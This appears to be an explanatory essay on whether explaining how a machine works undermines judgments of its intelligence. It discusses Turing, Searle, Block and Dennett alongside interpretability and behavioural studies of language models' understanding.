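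Weizenbaum began his article on ELIZA by claiming that once someone explains a seemingly intelligent program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer, he wrote, thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curiosity instead of as intelligent. He wanted his article to change readers' view of ELIZA in this way.

Knowing about a program did not always seem to dispel the impression that it was intelligent. In his 1976 book, Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. He was alarmed that someone who surely knew it was only a program could behave like this. But she could have known that without knowing its rules, and she may have wanted privacy simply because of what she was typing.

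People who build AI systems have often complained that others stop calling a program intelligent once they understand how it works. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, later compared intelligence to the unexplored regions of Africa, which disappear as soon as people discover them.

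The complaint is fair if people stop calling a machine intelligent only because it has met their standard, but they may also have learned that the standard was wrong. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote about minds and machines, guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion, he said he had realised that chess did not require thought. He had taken skill at chess as a sign of much wider abilities, which Deep Blue lacked. He could reasonably change his mind about this without believing that a machine can't think if its workings are understood.

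People can change their standard for intelligence even without an explanation of how a machine works. Many deny that language models are intelligent because they "only predict the next word", though nobody can yet say in full how the models do it. The phrase describes the task used in training, and is equally true of a model that repeats a memorised sentence and of one that works out that Dallas is in Texas before naming the state's capital.

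### What experiments have found

Turing was right that an observer's state of mind affects whether they judge something intelligent. In January 2000, judges in a contest at Dartmouth College interviewed people and programs one at a time. They mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. The people had done nothing mechanical, so the most likely reason is that the judges expected machines and were determined not to be fooled.

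Predictability seems to matter too. In studies published in 2010, Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people attribute more human qualities to a gadget or robot when they think it is unpredictable. This fits Turing's remark, although predicting a machine is not the same as explaining it.

The experiment closest to Weizenbaum's claim had the opposite result. In 2017 Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson showed 45 people a video of a small wheeled robot moving around a pen. About half of them also saw a live diagram of the robot's plan, with the active parts lit up. These viewers described what the robot was doing more accurately, and 65 per cent of them said that it was thinking, compared with 36 per cent of the others. Ratings of its intelligence hardly differed. The percentages represent only about 15 viewers and 8 viewers, so the difference could be due to chance. The diagram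 also described the robot in terms of its goals, which may have encouraged people to speak of thinking when a circuit diagram might not have.

Caroline van Straten and colleagues tested a different sort of disclosure with 168 children aged 7 to 10, who each met a humanoid robot. Some knew that an adult was operating it. They thought the robot less independent and less like a person than the other children did, but they trusted it as much and felt as close to it. These children had good reason to lower their estimate of the robot's intelligence, because some of what it appeared to have was the adult's.

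A description of a program can strongly affect how people see it even if it doesn't explain how the program works. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot, after telling each person that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Of those told that it was caring, 88 per cent believed afterwards that it cared. Of those told that it had no motives, 79 per cent thought it neutral, but only 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative thought it manipulative.

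None of these experiments taught people all of a machine's rules and then asked how intelligent it seemed. This would be easy to do with ELIZA, whose rules take a few minutes to learn. A control group should spend the same time learning the program's history, since any lecture about software might make the program seem more like software. Until someone runs such a test, Weizenbaum's claim is a plausible observation about himself and his colleagues, and the result for the robot with the visible plan is a reason to doubt that it applies to everyone.

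### Whether intelligence is in the eye of the observer

If people stop calling a machine intelligent once its workings are explained, then either they are wrong to stop, or they were wrong before, or whether it is intelligent depends on how people respond to it. Proudfoot defends a version of the third view in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. She concludes that, if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no fact about whether something is intelligent that is independent of observers.

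Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if what falls under it depends on how certain observers respond in certain conditions. Many think colour is like this, so that a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight, even if it looks different to someone who is colour-blind. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot gives Turing's criterion a similar form, on which a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on the questions. This is only a sufficient condition, because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail the game.

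Her main evidence is the 1948 passage. She also points out that the game measures how often the interrogator goes wrong, which would be an odd way to measure a machine's behaviour. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists two rival interpretations. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. On the inductive view, success in the game is good evidence that a machine has, or can imitate, the relevant features of a thinking brain.

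Turing's own words do not settle the matter. In 1948 he wrote of a temptation to "imagine" intelligence, which suggests a mistake. Proudfoot replies that Turing can't have thought it an error, because the game depends on the interrogator's imagining intelligence in the machine. But a test can use people's impressions without assuming that they are always right. In the 1952 discussion, Turing said that whether machines could pass his test was not the same question as whether they think, but was "near enough" for his purpose. He seems to have been choosing a practical substitute for the question rather than saying what thinking consists of.

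Under Proudfoot's criterion, a machine that seems intelligent to the jury is intelligent even if someone who has found its rules, such as its designer, can no longer see it that way. The interrogator must be average, and Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines, so the expert's opinion doesn't count.

If schools taught a machine's rules until the average adult could recognise them at work, the machine would stop appearing intelligent and would no longer meet the criterion, though nothing in it had changed. The test could prevent this by always requiring judges to be ignorant of the rules. But that would favour judges who can discern less, whereas daylight is the standard condition for judging colours because people can tell more colours apart in it.

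Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that the panel can't be swayed by who is playing, and the imitation game hides the machine for a similar reason. This justifies keeping the judges from knowing which contestant is the machine, but it doesn't show that fair judges must also be unable to understand how the machine works.

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent but prefers another version of the idea. In one version, to use colour again, being red is just looking red to the right people. In the other, the way things look only fixes which property we call "red", and scientists can then find out what that property is. Wheeler argues that Turing's view of intelligence is of the second kind. If so, the jury's responses pick out a property of the machine, and the machine still has that property after an engineer has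 explained how it works.

### A fully explained brain

Suppose neuroscientists worked out exactly how one woman's brain operates, so well that they could predict her side of any conversation. If explaining intelligence destroyed it, she would stop being intelligent when they finished, even though she could still repair clocks, learn Portuguese and quickly spot a bad argument.

Saying that the explanation corrected a mistake, and that she had never been intelligent, is no better. The same would apply to anyone whose brain works in a way that somebody could discover, which may be everyone. Turing's comparison of the mind with an onion makes a similar point. We find a mental operation that we can explain mechanically, decide that it isn't the real mind and strip it off. Turing asked whether, if we keep doing this, we ever reach the real mind or only a last skin with nothing in it. He did not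 offer this as a convincing argument, and it wouldn't convince Polanyi, who denied that anyone could specify the mind completely. But it shows that anyone who discounts every mental operation as soon as they understand it will find no intelligence in people either.

Perfect prediction apparently doesn't make most people think of a human being as a mere mechanism. In 2014 Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter published three experiments about imaginary technology that could predict all of a person's decisions, in two of them from brain activity. Most participants still thought the person acted of her own free will, unless the technology could also be used to manipulate her. They were judging free will in a story, so the results are only indirect evidence about intelligence.

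An explanation can correct a mistake by showing that an apparent ability was never there. If a student answers every question in an oral examination, and the examiners then find that her tutor was dictating the answers through an earpiece, they should change their minds about her. Similarly, ELIZA's rule for "I am" handles "I am unhappy" and "I am Belgian" in the same way, so the program can't have understood what the user said. Both conclusions depend on how the responses were produced, and not on the mere fact that they can be explained.

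Other explanations reduce our admiration but leave the ability intact. Someone who multiplies 98 by 97 in a second seems gifted until she explains how. The numbers are 2 and 3 less than 100. She subtracts the total, 5, from 100 to get 95, then multiplies 2 by 3 to get the last two digits, 06, which makes 9,506. Anyone can learn this in a minute, so it no longer seems remarkable, but she can still multiply the numbers. "Intelligent" is partly a word of praise, and people tend to withdraw praise from anything that turns out to be easy. Weizenbaum's observer thinks "I could have written that", but the program may still do what it appears to do.

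Intelligence seems best understood as a real ability, or a family of abilities. Explaining how a machine works may show that it lacks them, but can't take them away. Turing's remark is still true of how people use the word "intelligence". It remains difficult to say which abilities count, and whether it matters how a machine comes by them.

### Opacity as evidence

If a machine can still be intelligent after we explain how it works, then our failure to explain it is no reason to call it intelligent. Turing's sixteen-figure program was unpredictable, but nobody would call it clever. Turing noted that most of the programs we could put into a computer would do something that we can't make sense of or that looks completely random. Hardly any of those programs are intelligent, so the fact that a program is hard to understand is only very weak evidence that it is intelligent.

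A machine that can talk sensibly about almost anything must store a great deal, so a complete explanation of it can't be short. Turing thought about a billion binary digits would be enough to play the imitation game well, a million times the storage used by his program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. But being hard to explain in full doesn't show that something is intelligent. The Linux kernel is also hard to explain in full, and so is a large telephone directory if the explanation must cover why each person has their number.

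Searching for a trick and not finding one is better evidence of a machine's intelligence than merely being unable to explain what it does. Suppose a chatbot solves some hard problems, and an examiner wonders whether it memorised the solutions. If she searches its training data by a method that would usually find them, and finds none, she has good reason to think it worked them out. If the company refuses to let her see the data, she is equally unable to explain the answers, but she has learned nothing about where they came from.

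Finding out how a machine works can make it seem more intelligent. Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the correct answer "Austin" gave people a much better reason to believe it had combined two facts than the answer alone did.

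## Whether understanding depends on what happens inside the program

Turing thought that an examiner who can't trace a machine's steps can still judge whether it understands by asking it more questions. In June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson said in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and not by a chance arrangement of symbols. Turing replied in 1950 by imagining a machine that has to answer questions about a sonnet it has written.

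### An oral examination on a sonnet

The sonnet opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. He suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and says that Dickens's cheerful Mr Pickwick would surely not mind the comparison. The machine replies that a winter's day means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

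Examiners use such questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". A student who had memorised a commentary on the poem would soon have no answer, because each question depends on the answer before it. The answers also require several kinds of knowledge, including poetic metre, what counts as a compliment, and what people ordinarily mean by a phrase.

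Jefferson said a machine might artificially signal a feeling, but dismissed this as "an easy contrivance". Turing took the phrase to cover tricks such as playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and doubted that Jefferson would apply it to a machine that kept giving satisfactory answers. He also argued that anyone who needed to feel a machine's thoughts to believe in them would have to doubt other people's minds too.

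Mays rejected that choice, because we can have indirect knowledge of other minds without sharing their experiences. He also pointed out that Jefferson's claim was about causes, and good answers do not show that thoughts and feelings produced them. A bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys at typewriters might have produced the same words. He wrote that if a machine complained of toothache, we might suppose it had a gramophone record inside.

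Monkeys typing at random are not a serious objection, because their chance of producing even one relevant answer is negligible. A gramophone record is a better objection, but an ordinary recording can't respond to what the examiner says. A machine that answered by playing recordings would need one for everything the examiner might say.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses using only prewritten replies. Its programmers write one sensible reply to each thing a judge could type at the start of a conversation. They then do the same for each thing the judge could type next, and so on up to a fixed length, such as an hour of typing. The machine looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the stored reply, so an answer about Christmas can fit an earlier answer about winter.

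The machine's replies are as sensible as its programmers', but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. In this argument he rules out one process but does not specify which others would make behaviour intelligent.

Chess players already use a table of this kind. A set of files of under 20 terabytes records, for every position with seven or fewer pieces, whether the player to move can force a win. A program that consults them never throws away a win or a draw, and beats any grandmaster in positions that are hard to play. Few people would say that the program understands these endings, since it only looks up the position that follows each legal move.

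A table for conversation would have to be much larger. Suppose the judge asks five questions of 60 characters each. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2<sup>60</sup>, or 10<sup>18</sup>, sensible questions of this length. The table needs only one reply to each possible sequence of questions, so its size depends only on what the judge could ask. A one-question conversation needs 10<sup>18</sup> entries, which the world's computers could probably store. Three questions need 10<sup>54</sup> entries, about ten thousand for every atom in the Earth. All five need 10<sup>90</sup>, or about ten billion for every atom in the observable universe.

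The judge may also type nonsense. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10<sup>429</sup> sequences of 300 characters. The programmers could save space by giving the same puzzled reply to all the nonsensical sequences, but the machine would then need a way to recognise nonsense and would no longer be just a table.

Block replied that his argument did not require anyone to be able to build the machine. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge types, and a definition must give the right result even for machines that cannot be built. He considered adding a condition that excludes machines whose storage grows this explosively. But he argued that anyone who adds this condition has accepted that it matters how the machine produces its replies.

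This is a good defence against the definition. But Turing offered the examination as a way to find out about a machine, and for that purpose it only has to rule out alternatives that could exist, so the size of the table helps his case. The size also lets an examiner infer something about how a machine works from its answers. Kimi K3 stores only about 10<sup>13</sup> bits. If a network of that size gives sensible answers to any series of five questions, it can't be looking up whole conversations, and must build its replies from parts it reuses across many conversations. This doesn't show that the network understands those conversations, since ELIZA also built its replies from reusable parts and didn't understand the word "unhappy".

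### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle thought that no program could be enough for understanding, however it worked. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and boxes of Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese, and the book tells him which characters to send back, identifying them only by shape.

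Searle had in mind programs of the 1970s that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a badly burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate it, a good program answers that he didn't, although the story doesn't say so. Searle supposes that the rule book is so good that his answers are like those of a native speaker. He does everything a computer would do if it ran the program, and he still doesn't understand a word of the story. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The rule book may contain any program, even one that simulates each nerve cell of a Chinese speaker.

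According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he would still not understand Chinese.

But the system might still understand Chinese. When someone works out a chess program's moves on paper, as in Turing's experiment of 1948, the program may play much better than that person does. The person might not even know that the symbols stand for chess pieces. So a person can carry out a procedure without having the ability it provides. Searle could reply that playing chess well only requires good moves, whereas understanding requires more than good answers. That may be true, but it is what he set out to prove, and the story of the room doesn't prove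 it.

Searle also learns little about the program from the rule book. He can inspect and follow every rule, but he can't say what the program computes or how, and he doesn't even know that the story involves a hamburger. If the book contained Kimi K3, he would have to use about 104 billion weights for each word or part of a word. At one weight a second, each would take him about 3,300 years. He would be like Newman's visitor at Ravenna, who sees only coloured stones through his binoculars. A better investigator might discover that one group of notes always records what each character in the story has eaten, and she would then know much more about the program than Searle does.

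Searle would not have counted this as a discovery of understanding. On his view, the notes are still only shapes, and the investigator interprets them as being about food. He thought that brains understand because of their biological powers, and compared a computer simulation of understanding to a simulation of a storm, which doesn't make anything wet. His critics answered that a simulated calculation, unlike a simulated storm, is a real one. Understanding could be like the calculation or like the storm. Searle never said which powers of the brain produce it, so nobody can check whether a particular machine has them.

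### Dennett's stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett began with how people predict a chess computer's moves. In principle, they could work out its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but in practice even the designers of a good chess computer can't do either. A chess player can instead predict the move by assuming that the machine wants to win, knows the position and will choose the best move it can find. If only one move prevents checkmate, the player should expect that move.

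Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour in many different situations by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance, and it doesn't require looking inside the thing first.

This seems to make beliefs depend on our ignorance, because someone who could run the program fast enough would not need them. Dennett answered in *True Believers* (1981) by imagining Martians who can predict every movement of a human body from physics alone. They can predict exactly which keys a stockbroker's fingers will press when he orders some shares. But unless they also treat him as wanting the shares, they miss that he could have placed the same order in many other ways. This pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make a prediction. So people adopt the stance because a program is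 complex, but they are justified in adopting it because it works.

Block's table is a difficult case for Dennett, because the intentional stance would predict its replies well until the stored conversations ran out. In a 1985 essay defending Turing's test, Dennett relied on the table's impossible size. He argued that any real machine that passes a demanding examination must have abilities that would also show in many other situations. This seems reasonable for machines that people could build, but it doesn't explain why the impossible table would lack beliefs.

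### What each view needs from analysis

Block's view makes intelligence depend on the mechanism, so applying it requires knowing what the mechanism is. If every attempt at analysis fails, an examiner can still rule out a lookup table because of its size, but can conclude nothing more. Partial success gives answers about particular tasks. For example, the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer "Austin" found both a step through "Texas" and what looked like a memorised shortcut. When several explanations fit the same network, as with the small networks that compute "exclusive or", some may describe an intelligent process and others may not. An examiner would then also need a principle for choosing between them, which Block does not provide.

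For Searle, whether a machine understands does not depend on whether its program can be analysed. Even a complete explanation of the program would describe only more symbols, so it could not show that the machine understands, and a failure to explain the program would not be evidence of understanding either. On this view, nothing researchers might discover inside a network could refute his conclusion. The view is also of little use for judging which of two programs is more likely to misread a contract.

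Dennett's view doesn't depend on analysis, and people ordinarily take his intentional stance when analysis has failed. Partial analysis can still improve their predictions. Someone who knows that Haiku adds along parallel paths can predict what it will answer when researchers suppress one of them, but someone who only treats it as a competent adder can't. Dennett's view is more vulnerable to evidence from behaviour than to the failure of analysis. If a machine says that it knows a rule and then keeps breaking it, treating it as a believer in the rule gives wrong predictions.

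### A game board inside a network

The best-known evidence of the kind Block's view requires comes from a network that plays the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses this evidence in arguing that understanding consists in grasping connections and that some networks do this.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on such lists, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to continue a game with legal moves.

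To check that the network had not memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with the move C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games. In games that opened with C5, only about 0.02 per cent of this copy's moves were illegal. The four opening moves are equivalent if one turns or reflects the board. But the network received the names of the squares as arbitrary labels, so this symmetry could have helped it only if it had learned how the squares are arranged.

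The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Probes that took a weighted sum did badly, but more complicated ones had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. It was still unclear whether the network itself represented the board, because a complicated probe might compute the board from a record of the moves. Beckmann and Queloz compare the problem to finding jet streams in a climate model, since nobody thinks such a model understands jet streams.

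Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a weighted sum was enough after all. The earlier probes had classified each disc as black or white. The new ones classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and they read the whole board almost perfectly. A weighted sum can compute very little by itself, so the network must already have represented the board in nearly this form.

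Both groups also altered the representation, changing the recorded colour of a disc or erasing it. The network then chose moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal in the actual game. This is the strongest part of the evidence because it shows that the network uses its record of the board to choose moves.

However, the network does not use its picture of the board consistently. Near the end of a game, it seems to rely less on the board and more on simpler rules. Further analysis in 2024 found many such rules, including one that updates certain squares only after a move to A4 with particular neighbours occupied. Some units act as a clock and make moves to the edge more likely late in the game. The network's picture of the board may partly result from these narrow rules combined. Tracking 64 squares, each with three possible contents, is also much easier than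 tracking the world.

The evidence about real space is weaker. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from the activations of the language model Llama 2. But in 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that one can roughly estimate where cities are by counting how often their names occur together in ordinary text. A map that a probe can read might therefore be a by-product of learning which words go together. To show that a model uses the map, researchers would have to change a city's position in the activations and see whether the model's answers about distances and neighbours change to match.

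### Features, rules and shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three kinds. A model with conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. A model that understands the state of the world connects things by facts and keeps those facts up to date, as the Othello network does. A model with principled understanding has a rule that covers many facts, and their main example is the network that adds numbers using circles.

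A feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet has been offered as an example of conceptual understanding. It was active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it, in any of several languages. Researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects the model's output as well as responding to its input.

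Someone who agrees with Searle will ask what makes this pattern of numbers about a bridge. Beckmann and Queloz draw on a theory that explains meaning by function. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. Similarly, training may have kept the feature because it helped the model predict text about the bridge. If so, the feature has a function that it can perform badly, and applying it to something other than the bridge is a mistake. Searle later held that functions, even those of hearts, exist only relative to an observer's interests. If he is right, the theory fails for machines, but biologists also can no longer say, in the usual sense, that a damaged heart fails to perform its function.

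Some mechanisms do more than a lookup table but too little to count as understanding. For example, many language models can complete a repeated pattern. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text and "Michael" appears again, one attention head has already marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and another uses that mark to make "Jordan" more likely. The same mechanism works on random strings that were not in the model's training data, so it does not rely on a stored list of names, but it also needs no information about who Michael Jordan is.

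Models contain many mechanisms of different quality working at the same time, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the form of a logical argument, whatever the argument is about. Other mechanisms respond to whether the statements are plausible, and can override this circuit. A model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

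People make the same mistake. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard found that people accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 56 per cent when it was unbelievable. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too, but think people can notice and override them, which models mostly can't. They conclude that models understand some things, but that a series of good answers is not a strong reason to trust the next one, because a shortcut may have produced them.

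### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Behavioural tests support this caution. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that an examiner can infer from a few questions that a student understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haiku. If a model can give the right definition and still misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, an examiner can infer much less from the same questions. The paper calls this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

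Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models had to define each concept, decide whether examples fit it, write new examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it didn't.

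The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still got about 40 per cent of the writing tasks wrong, and the same share of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper reports a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the models were wrong in about 28 per cent of cases.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. It also points out that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how many mistakes are normal. Both objections are fair. The lack of a human comparison matters most for the psychology questions, which asked models to find biases in 40 posts from an internet forum, because people might well disagree about the answers. The post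 also halves all the error rates to undo the scaling, but according to the paper only the classification figures had been scaled, so the rate of 40 per cent for writing and editing stands.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers are consistent. They asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example of that concept. On average, the two answers conflicted in about 11 per cent of cases. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering. This inconsistency is harder to excuse than disagreement with human experts, because identifying it doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion of the right answer.

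Turing's examiner would probably have caught many of these failures. He changes a word in the poem and asks how that affects the poem, which is much closer to the tasks the models did badly on than asking for the definition of a metaphor would be. The results are therefore better evidence against examinations that ask for definitions than against the one Turing described.

The motley mix of mechanisms may explain why a model can define a concept but fail to apply it. The model may learn definitions mainly from texts that define things and learn to write poems mainly from poems, and the two resulting mechanisms may have little connection. Similarly, when the model Haiku explained how it adds, it described the method taught in schools instead of its own. But nobody has traced the mechanisms behind a definition and a failed application in the same model, so this explanation remains a guess.

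### How newer models do

No one seems to have repeated the potemkin test with models from 2026. The seven models in the original test are now old, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, finds that published evaluations generally test models less capable than the best available. The audit didn't rerun any of those evaluations, so it doesn't show that newer models would pass them.

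Other tests of whether models can apply what they know give mixed results. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean questions that required the same knowledge but differed in how much work it took to apply. When the researchers supplied the knowledge, the models scored 62.7 to 94.3 per cent on the most demanding questions. Also explaining how to apply it raised scores by 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points. Some models therefore failed to apply knowledge they had, though the best made few mistakes.

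The gap can be much wider when the question is what somebody else knows. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed tin of spoiled food. A model may answer correctly that she doesn't know the food is spoiled, and then predict that she will complain instead of paying. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that on one set of such stories, a Llama model identified the characters' mental states correctly 99.4 per cent of the time but applied them correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. The gap varied a good deal between models and tasks, and help in the prompt or further training partly closed it. At least some of the failures therefore occurred because a model didn't use an ability that it had or could easily acquire.

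More capable models did better on a similar task but still fell short of people. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 0.7 at predicting what characters would do given what they knew, compared with 0.92 for people. Most of the other models did little better than chance, and longer reasoning did not clearly improve scores. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), which studied AI agents in the game *Minecraft*, concludes that the best models' difficulty in applying general knowledge is "rapidly shrinking", and that working out what they need to know is now harder for them.

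Puzzles that each require a new rule are a purer test, because a model can't have memorised the rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the model must apply the same change to ten new grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right but solved all ten in fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

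If the model had an independent 63.5 per cent chance of solving each grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1 per cent of puzzles. If it always either found the rule and applied it perfectly or got nothing right, it would solve all ten in 63.5 per cent. The actual result lies between these. The model seems to find a rule that works in many puzzles, but in others it either has a rule that is only roughly right or makes mistakes in applying it.

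Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal states grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as moving or recolouring them, and much less by concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had formed general categories that apply across very different puzzles, though not the ones the puzzles' designers intended. This would count as conceptual understanding on Beckmann and Queloz's account, which doesn't require a machine's concepts to match ours.

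The study covered only models with public weights, and the strongest commercial models would probably do better. Beckmann and Queloz wrote in 2025 that language models typically had more difficulty than people with the original set of such puzzles, ARC-AGI. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, verified that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent.

Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by finding the internal state that represents the shopper's ignorance in the story of the spoiled tin and changing it, as others changed "Texas" to "California" in the sentence about Dallas. If this changed both the model's direct answer about what she knows and its prediction of what she will do, the model would be using one record of her knowledge for both, and its mistakes would lie in a later step. If only the direct answer changed, the model could state the fact but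 would not be using it to predict her behaviour. Dennett's stance would then work for one question and fail for the other, and Block would have a mechanism to judge. Searle would regard either result as a discovery about how the program manipulates symbols.
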